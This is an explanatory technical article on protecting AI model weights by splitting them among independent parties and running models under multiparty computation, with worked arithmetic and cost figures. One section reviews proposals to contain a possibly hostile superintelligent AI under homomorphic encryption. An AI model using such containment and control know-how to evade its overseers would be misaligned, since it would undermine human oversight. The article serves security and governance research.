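# Secret-sharing AI model weights across independent parties with multiparty computation

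## What would an end-to-end guarantee for model weights require?

A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs are close to the desired ones. What the model can do depends on their final values. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model or alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that weights could become an increasingly valuable target for theft as models grow more capable.

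Ordinary security keeps outsiders and most employees away from the weights, but the developer still has access because it needs them in plaintext (unencrypted) to run the model. Its leadership can therefore use the weights as it likes, and a government that can compel the company, or an intruder who controls its systems, can obtain them. Cryptography might prevent this by letting the developer divide the weights among several independent organisations, called share holders, which would train and run the model together without any of them being able to read it.

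### What a messaging company can truthfully say

In an end-to-end encrypted messaging service, the sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the recipient's phone has the key to unscramble it. The company's servers carry the scrambled version. If a court orders the company to produce a message, the company can truthfully say it has no readable copy, though it may still know who wrote to whom and when. This doesn't depend on anyone's good character, because the company lacks the key.

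This guarantee still depends on trusting the company, which writes the app and usually also tells each phone which key belongs to which contact. A dishonest company could ship an update that copies messages before encrypting them, or send out a false key. Published code and the option of comparing keys in person make this harder to hide, but they don't prevent it. So a company that says it cannot read users' messages is also implying that it could not secretly give itself that ability.

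An AI developer can't make either half of that claim about its weights. The messaging server can deliver a message without knowing its contents, but a server that runs a model has to calculate with the weights, and an ordinary chip can only do that if it has their values. The server turns the user's prompt into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, until it has the next word of the answer, then repeats the process for each word that follows.

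*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) lists both end-to-end encryption and tools for joint computation on secret data under "input privacy", the ability to process information without gaining interpretable access to it. The comparison between messages and large models is difficult because processing a message means little more than delivering it, while processing with a large model takes billions of multiplications per word.

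### Why splitting the key to a stored file is not enough

One simple approach is to encrypt the file that contains the weights and give several organisations a piece of the key. Secret sharing does this by splitting a number into random-looking pieces that reveal nothing about it unless enough of them are combined. For example, to split the secret 42, chosen from the range 0 to 99, between two parties, we draw a random number from the same range, say 87, and give it to one party. The other party gets 55. The two pieces add up to 142, and dropping the hundreds gives back 42, but either piece alone fits every possible secret equally well. Other versions let any K out of N pieces recover the secret. Ethereum's *Secret Sharing DAOs* (2014), an article on blockchain design, describes the standard one, in which the pieces are points on a polynomial of degree K−1.

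Suppose a developer encrypts its model's weights and gives shares of the key to five organisations, any three of which can together rebuild it. A thief who steals the disk cannot read the weights, and the developer cannot decrypt them alone. To run the model, three organisations send their shares to a server, which rebuilds the key, decrypts the file and loads the weights into its chips' memory. Whoever operates the server then has the plaintext weights and can copy them.

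Bluemke and colleagues call this the copy problem. A recipient of information gains control over its use, and usually no technical barrier stops them from sharing it further. They also mention a safe-deposit box with several locks as a physical way to share control over a document. The box protects the document only while it is inside, and a model in commercial service would have to be outside all day. The key holders' only real decision is whether to open the box the first time, because refusing later does nothing about a copy that already exists.

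### Computing without putting the weights back together

The developer therefore needs a way to use the weights without reassembling them. Multiparty computation (MPC) protocols let several parties compute a function of secret-shared data and learn only the agreed output. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the example of voters who jointly compute the result of a vote without showing one another their ballots. When MPC is applied to a model, each party keeps one share of every weight and does its part of the arithmetic on shares. The parties then pool their shares of the answer, and only the answer becomes readable.

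Homomorphic encryption (HE) does something similar with a single computer by allowing computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. For example, someone who receives an encrypted 2 and an encrypted 3 can produce an encrypted 5 without learning any of the three numbers. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows any computation, and Craig Gentry found the first such scheme in 2009. With FHE, an operator could run a model whose weights stay encrypted throughout and get an encrypted answer. Splitting the key makes more sense here than it did for the stored file, because the operator never needs the key to run the model and the key holders decrypt only the answers. The key holders could still combine their shares and decrypt the weights.

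HE and MPC require different kinds of trust. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) write in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* that HE relies on mathematical problems that experts believe to be hard, while MPC among three or more parties can give perfect secrecy as long as the parties do not collude. Confidential computing is a hardware-based alternative in which a chip decrypts data only inside a sealed area that the machine's own administrator cannot read.

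### A test in four parts

A developer could say about its weights what a messaging company says about messages only if no single party held the plaintext weights at any of these stages:

1. **When they are created.** A company that trains a model in the ordinary way and then distributes shares of it has already had the weights. Nobody else can check that it deleted every copy.
2. **In storage.** This includes backups and the intermediate versions that developers save during training.
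3. **While the model runs.** The split key fails here.
4. **When they are updated.** Developers go on training models after release. If they gather the weights in one place to do it, the protection ends that day.

At all four stages, it must also be impossible for any one party to change the arrangement alone. This is the second half of the messaging company's claim. A developer that spreads shares over three cloud accounts it controls satisfies the arithmetic of secret sharing but not this condition. The same goes for a developer that writes the software for every share holder and can push an update that none of them examines.

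Some stages are much harder to protect than others. Secret sharing alone protects the weights in storage. Running the model requires MPC or HE, and creating or updating it requires training under the same protection, which is a larger computation. Protecting only some stages can still have some value. If a developer trains in plaintext, distributes the shares and deletes its own copy, somebody who seizes its servers a year later will find no usable weights. But the public has to trust that the developer deleted its copy, and end-to-end encryption was supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

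### Earlier proposals to keep a model encrypted

The idea of running an AI that its operator cannot read began as a way to contain the AI. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, asked how to get useful output from a superintelligent program that might be hostile. He proposed running it under homomorphic encryption, well away from the private key. If the running program could detectably affect the world, an observer could tell it apart from a harmless encrypted program, which would break the encryption. The program would write its output in encrypted form, and the operators would then destroy the program. An encrypted check would decide whether the output was the code of a provably friendly AI, and the operators would decrypt only its one-bit result. If the result was positive, they would run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only what it produced.

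In the discussion under the post, Christiano named the friendliness test as the weak point. That problem applies to containment, but secret-sharing a commercial model's weights requires no proof about the model's character. Another gap in the design does affect weight sharing. Christiano treats the program as the adversary and assumes that whoever holds the private key can be trusted.

Andrew Trask, who blogs as iamtrask (2017), applied the idea to neural networks by training one with encrypted weights on readable data. Other researchers had encrypted the data and left the model readable. A network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, which homomorphic encryption can handle, plus a few curved functions. Trask replaced these functions with the first terms of a Taylor series (an approximation built from additions and multiplications) and scaled decimals up to whole numbers. His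 demonstrations were tiny, consisting of a network for the logical function XOR and a classifier of film reviews. He chose his encryption scheme because it was easier to explain, though he described it as possibly less secure.

Trask wanted to protect the model from theft while letting a human with the key release either single predictions or the whole model. On the four-part test, his design does well on running and updating, since the weights stay encrypted during both. It fails the further condition because one person with one key can decrypt the whole model.

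*FHE Can't Save Us* (2024), a forum post that its author has since revised, argues that a working cryptographic box would give dangerous power to whoever holds the keys. It suggests having several nations or institutions hold parts of the key and compute jointly. The author thinks the computational overhead rules this out, because MPC would add to the overhead of FHE. That is true of the scheme in the post, but MPC on secret shares does not need FHE. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) uses MPC in place of HE, arguing that it is faster and needs no unproven assumption about hard problems. MPC does need an assumption about the people who hold the shares, which for a frontier model may well be less reliable than the assumption about hard problems.

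### From containing a model to sharing control of it

Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, with Trask among the co-authors, first asked the question in its present form, which is whether two or more parties can train a model together so that each has to consent to every forward and backward pass. A forward pass runs the model from input to output, and a backward pass works out how to change each weight during training. They named HE and MPC as the only existing techniques but judged both too resource-intensive for training large networks. They proposed giving each party some of the layers in plaintext instead.

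Their question is about consent, while the four-part test is about secrecy. If every party has to consent, then no party can hold all the weights, since it could run the model by itself. But keeping the weights secret from each party doesn't require everyone's consent. If any three of five share holders can run the model, no single one can read the weights, but three can still approve a use that the other two object to. Requiring all five gives everyone a veto, but then a bankruptcy or power cut at any one of them stops the service.

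Bluemke and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, gave several reasons to share control of a model. Organisations that pool data, computing power or staff to build a model may want a say in how it later makes money. A company and the public may want different things from a model. A company might also share control with an outside body to prove that it obeys a law, because that body would then know how and when the model is used. Bluemke and colleagues point to MPC as a way to enforce limits cryptographically, whereas a contract could only threaten legal consequences. Their argument leaves open whether MPC can handle a large model.

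*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* describes this goal as a research problem called "shared model governance", which means distributing control over training or inference (running a trained model to produce outputs) so that either requires the agreement of all parties. It lists model splitting, MPC or HE, and secure hardware as possible methods, and calls for proof-of-concept demonstrations of each. For MPC, it suggests that a model creator split every parameter into shares and distribute them. The creator would need the plaintext weights to do that, so the suggestion as it stands fails the first part of the test.

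A trial of the hardware route soon followed. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, set up an evaluation in which a sealed chip ran only code that both Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute had approved. The institute never saw the weights, and Anthropic never saw the test questions. The trial showed that two organisations can enforce joint approval of a computation, but Anthropic still held the weights itself.

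### A literature written to protect users

The technical papers call for much the same caution, because researchers have developed MPC and HE for machine learning mainly to protect people's data. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* presents MPC as a way for a company to learn from its users' data without accessing it. OpenMined's programming tutorial, *Encrypted Deep Learning Classification with PyTorch & PySyft*, describes a typical set-up in which a server trains a model on its own data, a client brings private data, both sides encrypt what they have, and the client gets a prediction. The tutorial encrypts the model too, but this falls short of what a developer would need for its weights, because it hides them from the client and not from the server, which trained the model and knows every weight.

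Performance figures from such systems need the same care. When one party knows the weights, a protocol can multiply a secret prompt by known numbers, which usually takes less work than multiplying two numbers that must both stay secret. A system that is fast for this reason would slow down if nobody were allowed to know the weights. Even if the share holders cared only about the weights and left the prompts readable, they would win back very little of that time. After the first layer, every intermediate value depends on the weights, and a party that saw enough of those values could solve for the weights, so the protocol has to hide them as well.

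## How can several parties run a model that none of them can read?

A neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so the parties can run most of the model if they can add and multiply numbers of which each party holds only a piece. Most of the difficulty comes from the few other functions in the model.

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same structure. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer replaces this list with a new one of the same length, and the final list determines the next token. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every prompt, unlike the weights.

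### Adding is free, but multiplying takes a message

Suppose two parties, A and B, hold a weight of 7 and an activation of 5 as shares modulo 100, so they keep only the last two digits of every result. A's share of the weight is 62 and B's is 45. A's share of the activation is 91 and B's is 14.

To add the two secrets, each party adds its own shares without sending the other anything. A gets 53 and B gets 59, which together make 112, or 12 after dropping the hundreds. Multiplying a secret by a number everyone knows is just as easy, because each party can multiply its own share by that number.

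Multiplying two secrets is harder. In shares, 7 × 5 becomes (62 + 45) × (91 + 14), which expands into four products. A can compute 62 × 91 alone and B can compute 45 × 14, but 62 × 14 and 45 × 91 each need one number from A and one from B. If either party sent its share of a secret to the other, the recipient could work out that secret.

The usual way round this comes from Donald Beaver's *Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization* (1991). Before the computation starts, the parties receive shares of a "Beaver triple", which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. Neither party knows any of the three. In this example:

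| | Actual value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight x | 7 | 62 | 45 |
| Activation y | 5 | 91 | 14 |
| a | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| b | 20 | 73 | 47 |
| c = a × b | 0 (from 600) | 58 | 42 |

The multiplication then goes as follows, always modulo 100:

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of the weight. A gets 51 and B gets 26. They exchange these results and add them, so both learn that x − a is 77.
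2. They do the same with b and the activation. A gets 18, B gets 67, and both learn that y − b is 85.
3. Each party works out its share of the product from the identity xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b). A computes 58 + 77 × 73 + 85 × 11 + 77 × 85, which gives 59. B computes 42 + 77 × 47 + 85 × 19, which gives 76. Only A includes the last term, since otherwise it would count twice.

The shares 59 and 76 add up to 135, which is 35 modulo 100, and 7 × 5 = 35. The parties can exchange the messages in steps 1 and 2 at the same time, so the multiplication takes one communication round.

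Both parties now know the numbers 77 and 85, but this doesn't help them. The 30 came at random from 0 to 99, so 77 would have been just as likely if the weight had been 8 or 93.

The same identity works for matrices, with random matrices in place of a and b and their product in place of c. The weights don't change between tokens, so the parties can open the masked weight matrix once and reuse it. Each new token then needs only a fresh mask for the activations and its product with the weight mask.

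### Three parties can multiply without triples

Three parties can use a simpler method, as long as no two of them pool their shares. It splits each secret into three pieces and gives every party two of them. *ABY3* (Mohassel and Rindal, 2018) built a machine-learning framework on this "replicated" sharing, and *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used the same sharing to run LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights.

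For example, 7 can be split into 50, 30 and 27, and 5 into 12, 61 and 32. Multiplying them out gives nine products, and for every one of the nine, some party holds both of the numbers it needs:

| Party | Pieces of 7 | Pieces of 5 | What it computes | Result modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 30 | 12, 61 | 50×12 + 30×12 + 50×61 | 10 |
| 2 | 30, 27 | 61, 32 | 30×61 + 27×61 + 30×32 | 37 |
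| 3 | 27, 50 | 32, 12 | 27×32 + 50×32 + 27×12 | 88 |

The results add up to 135, which counts as 35. Each party now has one piece of the answer and needs a second to continue, so each party sends its own to a neighbour. Before sending it, the party adds a random number, because the piece depends on the secrets. The three random numbers add up to zero, so they don't change the answer, and the parties can generate them from seeds they agreed on at the start. Each party therefore sends one number per multiplication.

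Hu (2023) formally proves in *ABY3 Multiplication and Array Shuffling* that this type of multiplication is secure against semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn from what they see. Such proofs show that a party could have generated everything it receives by itself, using only random numbers and what it was already entitled to know.

Replicated sharing works best on matrix products. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each output is a sum of 4,096 products. A party can add up all its terms for an output before sending anything, so it sends only 4,096 numbers for the whole layer, which has nearly 17 million weights. Doubling the number of inputs would double each party's arithmetic without changing how much it sends.

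Any two of the three parties together hold all the pieces, so the collusion threshold is one. A larger group can have a higher threshold, but replicated sharing then needs many more pieces. With seven parties and a threshold of three, each secret is split into 35 pieces, and each party stores 20 of them.

Shamir sharing, the polynomial method mentioned earlier for splitting a key, needs only one number per party. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the secret is the polynomial's constant term. The polynomial's degree equals the collusion threshold t, so with t = 1 it is a straight line. Working modulo the prime 101, we could hide the weight 7 in the line 7 + 30x and give three parties its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 37, 67 and 97. Any two of these points determine the line, but a single point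 is consistent with every possible secret. The line 5 + 12x hides the activation 5 in the same way and gives shares of 17, 29 and 41.

The parties can still add without exchanging messages. To multiply, each party can multiply its own two shares, which gives 23, 24 and 38. These numbers lie on a curve that passes through 35 at x = 0, so they encode the right answer. But the curve has degree two, so it takes three points to determine it instead of two. Another multiplication would raise the degree again, so the parties exchange messages to get back to a straight line. In general, recovering such a product takes 2t + 1 parties, which is why this method needs an honest majority.

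### Keeping the decimal point in place

These protocols work with whole numbers, but weights and activations are decimals. The parties therefore store each value with a fixed number of decimal places. With two decimal places, 1.50 becomes 150 and 2.25 becomes 225. Their product, 33,750, stands for 3.3750, which has four decimal places, so the parties drop the last two digits to get 337, or 3.37. Without this truncation, repeated multiplications would add digits until the numbers became too large for the protocol to represent.

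Someone who can see the 33,750 can truncate it to 337 by dropping the last two digits. Suppose instead that two parties hold it modulo 100,000, as 81,296 and 52,454. If each drops the last two digits of its own share, they get 812 and 524, which add up to 1,336. Most of the error comes from wrap-around. The original shares add up to 133,750, which is 100,000 too much, and truncation turns that surplus into 1,000. Without the surplus, the result would still be 336 instead of 337, because the discarded 96 and 54 would have carried a 1.

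CrypTen, an MPC library for machine learning, and several other systems use a version of this shortcut in which the large error is rare. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024), a system for running language models between two parties, avoids it because later work found that it fails the standard definition of security. Sigma uses exact truncation instead, which requires checking whether the shares wrapped around and whether the discarded digits carried. This takes one round and two bits of communication when the parties know in advance that the number is well below the limit, and three rounds otherwise.

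The loss of precision itself does little harm. When Gupta and colleagues kept 12 binary digits after the point, the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 correctly predicted 72.99% of the final words in a standard test, compared with 73.14% in ordinary arithmetic.

### The functions that resist sharing

Between its matrix products, a transformer uses a few functions that addition and multiplication cannot express exactly:

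- **Activation functions**, such as GeLU and SiLU, leave large positive numbers almost unchanged and turn large negative ones into nearly zero, with a smooth bend in between.
- **Softmax** turns a list of scores into positive proportions that add up to one. It subtracts the largest score from all of them, raises *e* to the power of each result, and divides by the total.
- **Normalisation** rescales a list of activations to a standard size, which requires dividing by a square root.

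*SecP-Tuning* (2025), a paper on adapting language models under multiparty computation, explains that the parties have to break functions such as softmax down into additions, multiplications and comparisons. Softmax is especially difficult because the number of attention scores it processes grows with the square of the text's length.

Even a comparison takes many steps. To tell whether a secret number is negative, the parties need the leading bit of the sum of their shares, which depends on carries from all the lower bits. They can convert the number into shares of its individual bits and run the addition as a logical circuit. In the three-party protocol of *High-Throughput Semi-Honest Secure Three-Party Computation with an Honest Majority* (2016), each party sends one bit for every AND gate and nothing for XOR gates. This is very little data, but a carry has to pass through several AND gates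 in turn, and each adds a round of communication.

Jandali and colleagues describe hybrid systems that compute matrix products on secret shares and switch to garbled circuits for comparisons and activation functions. In a garbled circuit, one party encrypts a logical circuit and the other evaluates it without learning the values inside. Garbled circuits need fewer rounds of communication but much more cryptographic work per gate. Recent systems for language models mostly use polynomial approximation or function secret sharing instead.

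### Replacing a curve with polynomials

A polynomial needs only additions and multiplications, so the parties can compute it on shares. Dong and colleagues replace GeLU with zero below −4 and with the input itself above 3, because the function nearly equals those values there. Between −4 and 3 they fit two polynomials, one of degree three and one of degree six. The approximation is off by at most about 0.014.

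The parties compute both polynomials every time, because knowing which formula applies would reveal roughly how large the activation is. They then use three secret comparisons to produce secret zeros and ones, and multiply the results by these to remove those that don't apply.

For softmax, Dong and colleagues replace *e* to the power x with (1 + x/32) to the 32nd power, which takes five squarings. At x = −1 this gives 0.362 instead of the true value, 0.368. They also compute the reciprocal of the softmax total once and multiply every entry by it, since division takes much more work than multiplication. On their language tests, scores stayed within about 0.01 of the ordinary model's.

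Earlier systems saved more work with cruder formulas. MPCFormer replaced GeLU with a simple quadratic and then retrained the model to recover the lost accuracy. This is reasonable for a company that has its own weights in plaintext. If nobody has them, the share holders would have to retrain the model under MPC too, so an approximation that works with existing weights is much more useful to them.

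### Splitting the function instead of the number

Function secret sharing (FSS) splits a function g into two parts, g₀ and g₁, so that g₀(x) + g₁(x) = g(x) for every x. Each party holds one part, which by itself hides g, and both parties know the input x.

It may seem odd to hide the function, since everyone knows that the model uses GeLU. The secret is a mask. Suppose the parties want to test whether a secret digit is 5 or more. A dealer, who prepares random material in advance, chooses a random mask of 3, and the parties will later see only the digit plus 3, modulo 10. The dealer writes out the answers for each masked value from 0 to 9:

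| Masked value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the real digit 5 or more? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Anyone who saw this table could work out the mask, so the dealer splits every entry into two random-looking bits and gives each party one row of them. If the real digit is 6, the parties see 9. Each party looks up entry 9 in its own row without exchanging any messages, and the two bits combine to give 1.

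The table for a 50-bit number would have about a quadrillion entries. FSS makes this practical by compressing each party's row into a short key, from which the party can compute any entry it needs. A key for comparing 50-bit numbers takes roughly 700 bytes, calculated with Gupta and colleagues' formula.

Their system also keeps the tables small. GeLU differs from a simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, only between −4 and 4, and the difference is symmetrical. They compute the simpler function with a comparison and look up the difference in a 256-entry table. The whole step takes five rounds of messages in their GPU version. Finding the largest of 128 scores for a softmax takes 14 rounds, because the parties compare scores in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and each stage takes two rounds.

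Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, replace these separately designed protocols with a common recipe that computes each function mainly through a batch of comparisons and one table lookup. They find that activation functions and rescaling still account for most of the remaining overhead, rather than the matrix products. However, they treat the weights as public unless stated otherwise, which makes the matrix products less demanding than they would be if the share holders had to keep the weights secret.

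### What preprocessing supplies

Triples, masks and FSS keys don't depend on the prompt, so the parties can prepare them before it arrives. Doing much of the cryptographic work in this preprocessing step shortens the wait for an answer.

The parties use up this material, because every new secret needs a new mask. If they used a mask of 30 for a weight of 7 and again for a weight of 12, they would see 77 and then 82 and know that the second weight was larger by 5. Passing 128 tokens through the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 takes 45 million SiLU evaluations. In the version of Sigma for ordinary processors, each evaluation needs a key of about 1.5 kilobytes, so each party would use up about 66 gigabytes of keys on SiLU alone.

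Gupta and colleagues assume that a trusted dealer produces this material, but note that the two parties could generate it with another protocol. The dealer knows all the masks, so it could read the secrets if either party showed it the masked values. Three parties using replicated sharing can do ordinary multiplication without a dealer.

Sigma would also need a change to protect weights from everyone, because one of its two parties is the model's provider, which knows the weights and the masks on them. In PUMA, the model owner can stay outside the computation and give shares to three parties who never see the weights. That is closer to what a developer would need, although the owner still has the plaintext weights at the start.

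### One token through one layer

The 7-billion-weight Llama 2 has 32 layers, and each layer represents a token as a list of 4,096 activations. If three parties run it with replicated sharing, at each layer they hold shares of all the weights and of the activations from the previous layer.

| Step | What the parties compute | Messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise | Rescale the 4,096 activations | Yes, over several rounds |
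| Query, key and value | Multiply the list by three weight matrices | Yes, 12,288 numbers from each party |
| Mark the position | Rotate the query and key by publicly known angles | Only for truncation |
| Score earlier tokens | Multiply the query by the key of each token so far | Yes, since both are secret |
| Softmax | Turn the scores into proportions, in 32 separate groups | Yes, over many rounds |
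| Combine | Add up the tokens' values in those proportions, then multiply by a fourth matrix | Yes, 4,096 numbers for each of the two products |
| Add the original list | Add the layer's input to the result | No |
| Normalise again | Rescale the new list | Yes, over several rounds |
| Widen | Multiply by two matrices, giving two lists of 11,008 | Yes, 22,016 numbers |
| Activate | Apply SiLU to one list and multiply it by the other | Yes, over several rounds |
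| Narrow | Multiply by a final matrix to return to 4,096 | Yes, 4,096 numbers |
| Add again | Add the list from before the second normalisation | No |

Only the two additions need no communication. The counts for the matrix products leave out the messages for truncation, which follows each product.

The layer's seven matrices contain about 202 million weights, but each party sends only about 42,500 numbers to multiply by all of them. The rounds of communication are a bigger problem. A party can't start on the softmax until it has its shares of the scores, and no layer can start before the previous one has finished, so the waiting adds up over 32 layers and starts again with the next token. The total delay depends heavily on how far apart the parties are.

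At the end of the layer, each party has shares of a new list of activations, in the same form as the shares it started with. Dong and colleagues rely on this to chain any number of layers together. If every step starts and ends with shares, no plaintext appears in between. The keys and values of earlier tokens also stay in shares for use in processing the next token.

Before the first layer, the model looks up each token's list of numbers in a large table of weights. If the prompt is secret, the parties can't go straight to the right row. Dong and colleagues compare the secret token with every entry in the vocabulary, which gives a one for the match and zeros elsewhere, and then multiply the table by the result. If the parties were allowed to see the prompt, each could instead pick out its own share of the right row.

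### Why the activations must stay secret too

The awkward functions cause most of the delay. Revealing their inputs, computing them in plaintext and sharing out the results again would be faster but unsafe, even when only the weights need protecting, because a party can solve for the weights from a fairly small number of intermediate values.

Suppose one output of a matrix product depends on two inputs and two unknown weights, v and w. A party sees that inputs of 1 and 2 give an output of 11, so v + 2w = 11. For the next token, it sees that inputs of 2 and 1 give 10, so 2v + w = 10. Only v = 3 and w = 4 satisfy both equations, so the party learns both weights.

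A matrix with 4,096 inputs has 4,096 unknown weights for each output, so the party needs 4,096 such equations per output. Each token supplies one equation for every output, so the party needs 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words of English. If the columns of X are the inputs for those tokens and the columns of Y are the outputs, then Y = WX, and the party recovers the whole weight matrix as W = YX⁻¹. Rounding errors would make the solution less accurate, and the activations of a real model are less varied than random numbers, so an attacker would want more text, which a commercial service would provide within seconds.

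The shortcut exposes these input-output pairs. In the layer above, the second normalisation produces the input to the widening matrices, and SiLU takes one of their outputs as its input. If the parties computed both functions in plaintext, they would see complete pairs for a matrix of 45 million weights in each of the 32 layers. Gupta and colleagues criticise an earlier system, THE-X, for revealing intermediate values in this way, though their concern is the standard definition of security rather than weights in particular.

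### What everyone can see, and who gets the answer

MPC hides numbers but not the program that processes them. Every party knows the model's architecture, including the number of layers and the size of each matrix, because it needs these to run the computation. The parties also know how many tokens go in and come out. Timing reveals little beyond this, as long as the parties do the same work whatever the secret values are.

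Some models need extra computation to meet that condition. A mixture-of-experts model, for instance, saves computation by sending each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The choice depends on the activations, so the share holders must either reveal which sub-networks they use or hide the choice, most simply by running them all. Even the preprocessing material can leak information if its size varies with the masks, and Ma and colleagues design their keys to prevent this.

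The model's last step is to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The parties can find the highest score by secret comparisons and keep the chosen token in shares, which they can feed back in to generate the next token. In PUMA, the three parties send their shares of the result to the client, who alone combines them, so the parties see neither the prompt nor the answer. They could instead agree to open the answer among themselves, for example to check it before release, while keeping the weights in shares. It is safer to release only the chosen token, because the recipient could learn much more about the last weight matrix from the full list of scores.

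## How much does it cost to run a large language model this way?

Published systems take between a few seconds and a few minutes to process a short prompt with a model of 7 to 13 billion weights. In plaintext, a 7-billion-weight model takes about 0.4 seconds. PUMA's run is the slowest of the local runs in the table below and the only one of them that hides the weights from every party.

| Source and model | Parties | Hardware and network | Prompt | Running time | Traffic | Prepared beforehand | Who can see the weights |
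|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues (PUMA), LLaMA-7B | 3 | One 128-thread server each, no GPU; 0.1 ms round trip | 8 tokens | 200 s | 1.79 GB | – | None of the three |
| Gupta and colleagues (Sigma), Llama 2 7B | 2 and a dealer | One GPU each; 9.4 Gbit/s, 0.05 ms | 128 tokens | 23 s | 12.1 GB | 255 GB of keys, 238 s | The model's provider, which is one of the two |
| Same, Llama 2 13B | 2 and a dealer | Same | 128 tokens | 38 s | 18.9 GB | 419 GB of keys, 397 s | Same |
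| Same, Llama 2 13B over a slow network | 2 and a dealer | One GPU each; 0.3 Gbit/s, 60 ms | 128 tokens | 8.3 min | 18.9 GB | 419 GB of keys | Same |
| Ma and colleagues (FuseFSS), LLaMA-7B | 2 and a dealer | One newer GPU each; local link | 64 tokens | 8.9 s | – | 134 GB of keys, 5 s without delivery | Everyone, by default |
| Same, Llama 3.1 8B | 2 and a dealer | Same | 64 tokens | 10.6 s | – | 160 GB of keys, 7 s without delivery | Same |

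Most AI models run on graphics chips called GPUs. Each running time covers one pass through the model, which produces one new token. All of these systems assume that the parties follow the protocol, and protecting against cheating would make them more expensive to run.

### Why PUMA took 200 seconds

Dong and colleagues' shared model needed three large servers running for over three minutes each to produce one token, or about ten server-minutes in all. Although this is very slow, the method works. On a test question about the largest animal, the shared model produced the same words as the plaintext model for more than 20 tokens.

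The network accounted for little of this time. Sending 1.79 gigabytes takes less than a second at 20 gigabits per second, the more cautious reading of the bandwidth Dong and colleagues report. With a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds, even 5,000 communication rounds would add only half a second. Nearly all of the time therefore went on work inside the servers, which had no GPUs.

A four-token prompt took 122 seconds and an eight-token prompt took 200, so each extra token added about 20 seconds. Producing a second token after the eight-token prompt took another 164 seconds and 2.06 gigabytes of traffic. That is almost exactly the traffic expected for nine tokens, which suggests that the servers processed the whole text again. If they had kept the keys and values of the earlier tokens in shares, they would have had to process only the new token, and the traffic would have been roughly a ninth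 as large.

Multiplying by the weights accounts for only a small part of the traffic. As the last section showed, each party sends about 42,500 numbers per token to multiply by the seven weight matrices in one layer. At 8 bytes per number, that comes to 87 megabytes per party for 32 layers and eight tokens, or 0.26 gigabytes for all three parties. Dong and colleagues don't say whether their 1.79 gigabytes is the total or one server's traffic. The weight matrices account for about 15% of it if it is the total, or about 5% if it is one server's. The rest comes mainly from truncation, softmax, SiLU and normalisation.

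Larger models need less traffic per weight. Traffic depends on how many activations a model computes, and a model with a hundred times as many weights computes far fewer than a hundred times as many activations.

### GPUs and a dealer

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues processed 128 tokens with the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 in 38 seconds. Their two parties used GPUs and function secret sharing. This method needs less communication than ordinary secret sharing but more computation, which GPUs do well. CrypTen, the main earlier system with GPU support, ran out of memory on the 7-billion-weight version.

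The 38 seconds do not include the dealer's work, which has to be repeated for every prompt because each one needs new keys. The dealer took 41 seconds to generate 419 gigabytes of keys and 357 seconds to deliver them, so the whole job took more than seven minutes.

A service can prepare keys at quiet times so its users don't have to wait for them. But a busy service has few quiet times, and on this equipment key delivery would limit how many prompts it could handle. In one hour, the two GPUs could process about 95 prompts, while the network could deliver keys for ten. Over the slower network in the table, delivering the keys for one prompt would take about three hours.

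Gupta and colleagues put the overhead for the 7-billion-weight model at 73 times the plaintext running time (27 seconds against 0.37). Including the preparation, it is about 700 times. The keys also slow down the run itself. In BERT-large, an older and much smaller language model, moving keys from ordinary memory into the GPU took half of the running time, and exchanging messages took another 28%.

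One of Sigma's two parties, the model provider, knows the weights, but the system would probably not be much slower if neither did. Sigma already multiplies masked weights by masked activations, and the provider's knowledge of the masks doesn't save any of that work. If an outside owner supplied the masked weights and only the dealer knew the masks, the two parties could run the same steps without either being able to read the model.

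The dealer would have to be a third independent organisation, because it could work with either party to recover every weight. A developer would therefore need three organisations, as in PUMA. The run would be much faster, but each prompt would require hundreds of gigabytes of keys.

Two-party systems without a dealer are slow and send a lot of data. Ma and colleagues tested two such systems, BOLT and BumbleBee, which combine secret sharing with homomorphic encryption. Each took about five minutes to process 128 tokens with BERT, and BOLT sent 58 gigabytes. FuseFSS, which uses a dealer, took 1.1 seconds and sent 0.9 gigabytes with the base version of BERT, not counting preparation. The times aren't directly comparable because BOLT and BumbleBee ran on CPUs and FuseFSS ran on GPUs, but the hardware doesn't explain the difference in traffic.

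### Why better protocols for the awkward functions help less in large models

On the same machines, FuseFSS ran the base version of BERT 1.4 times as fast as Sigma because it uses a shared method to compute functions such as softmax and SiLU. For LLaMA-7B, the speedup ranged from 1.09 times with a 16-token prompt to 1.22 times with a 64-token prompt.

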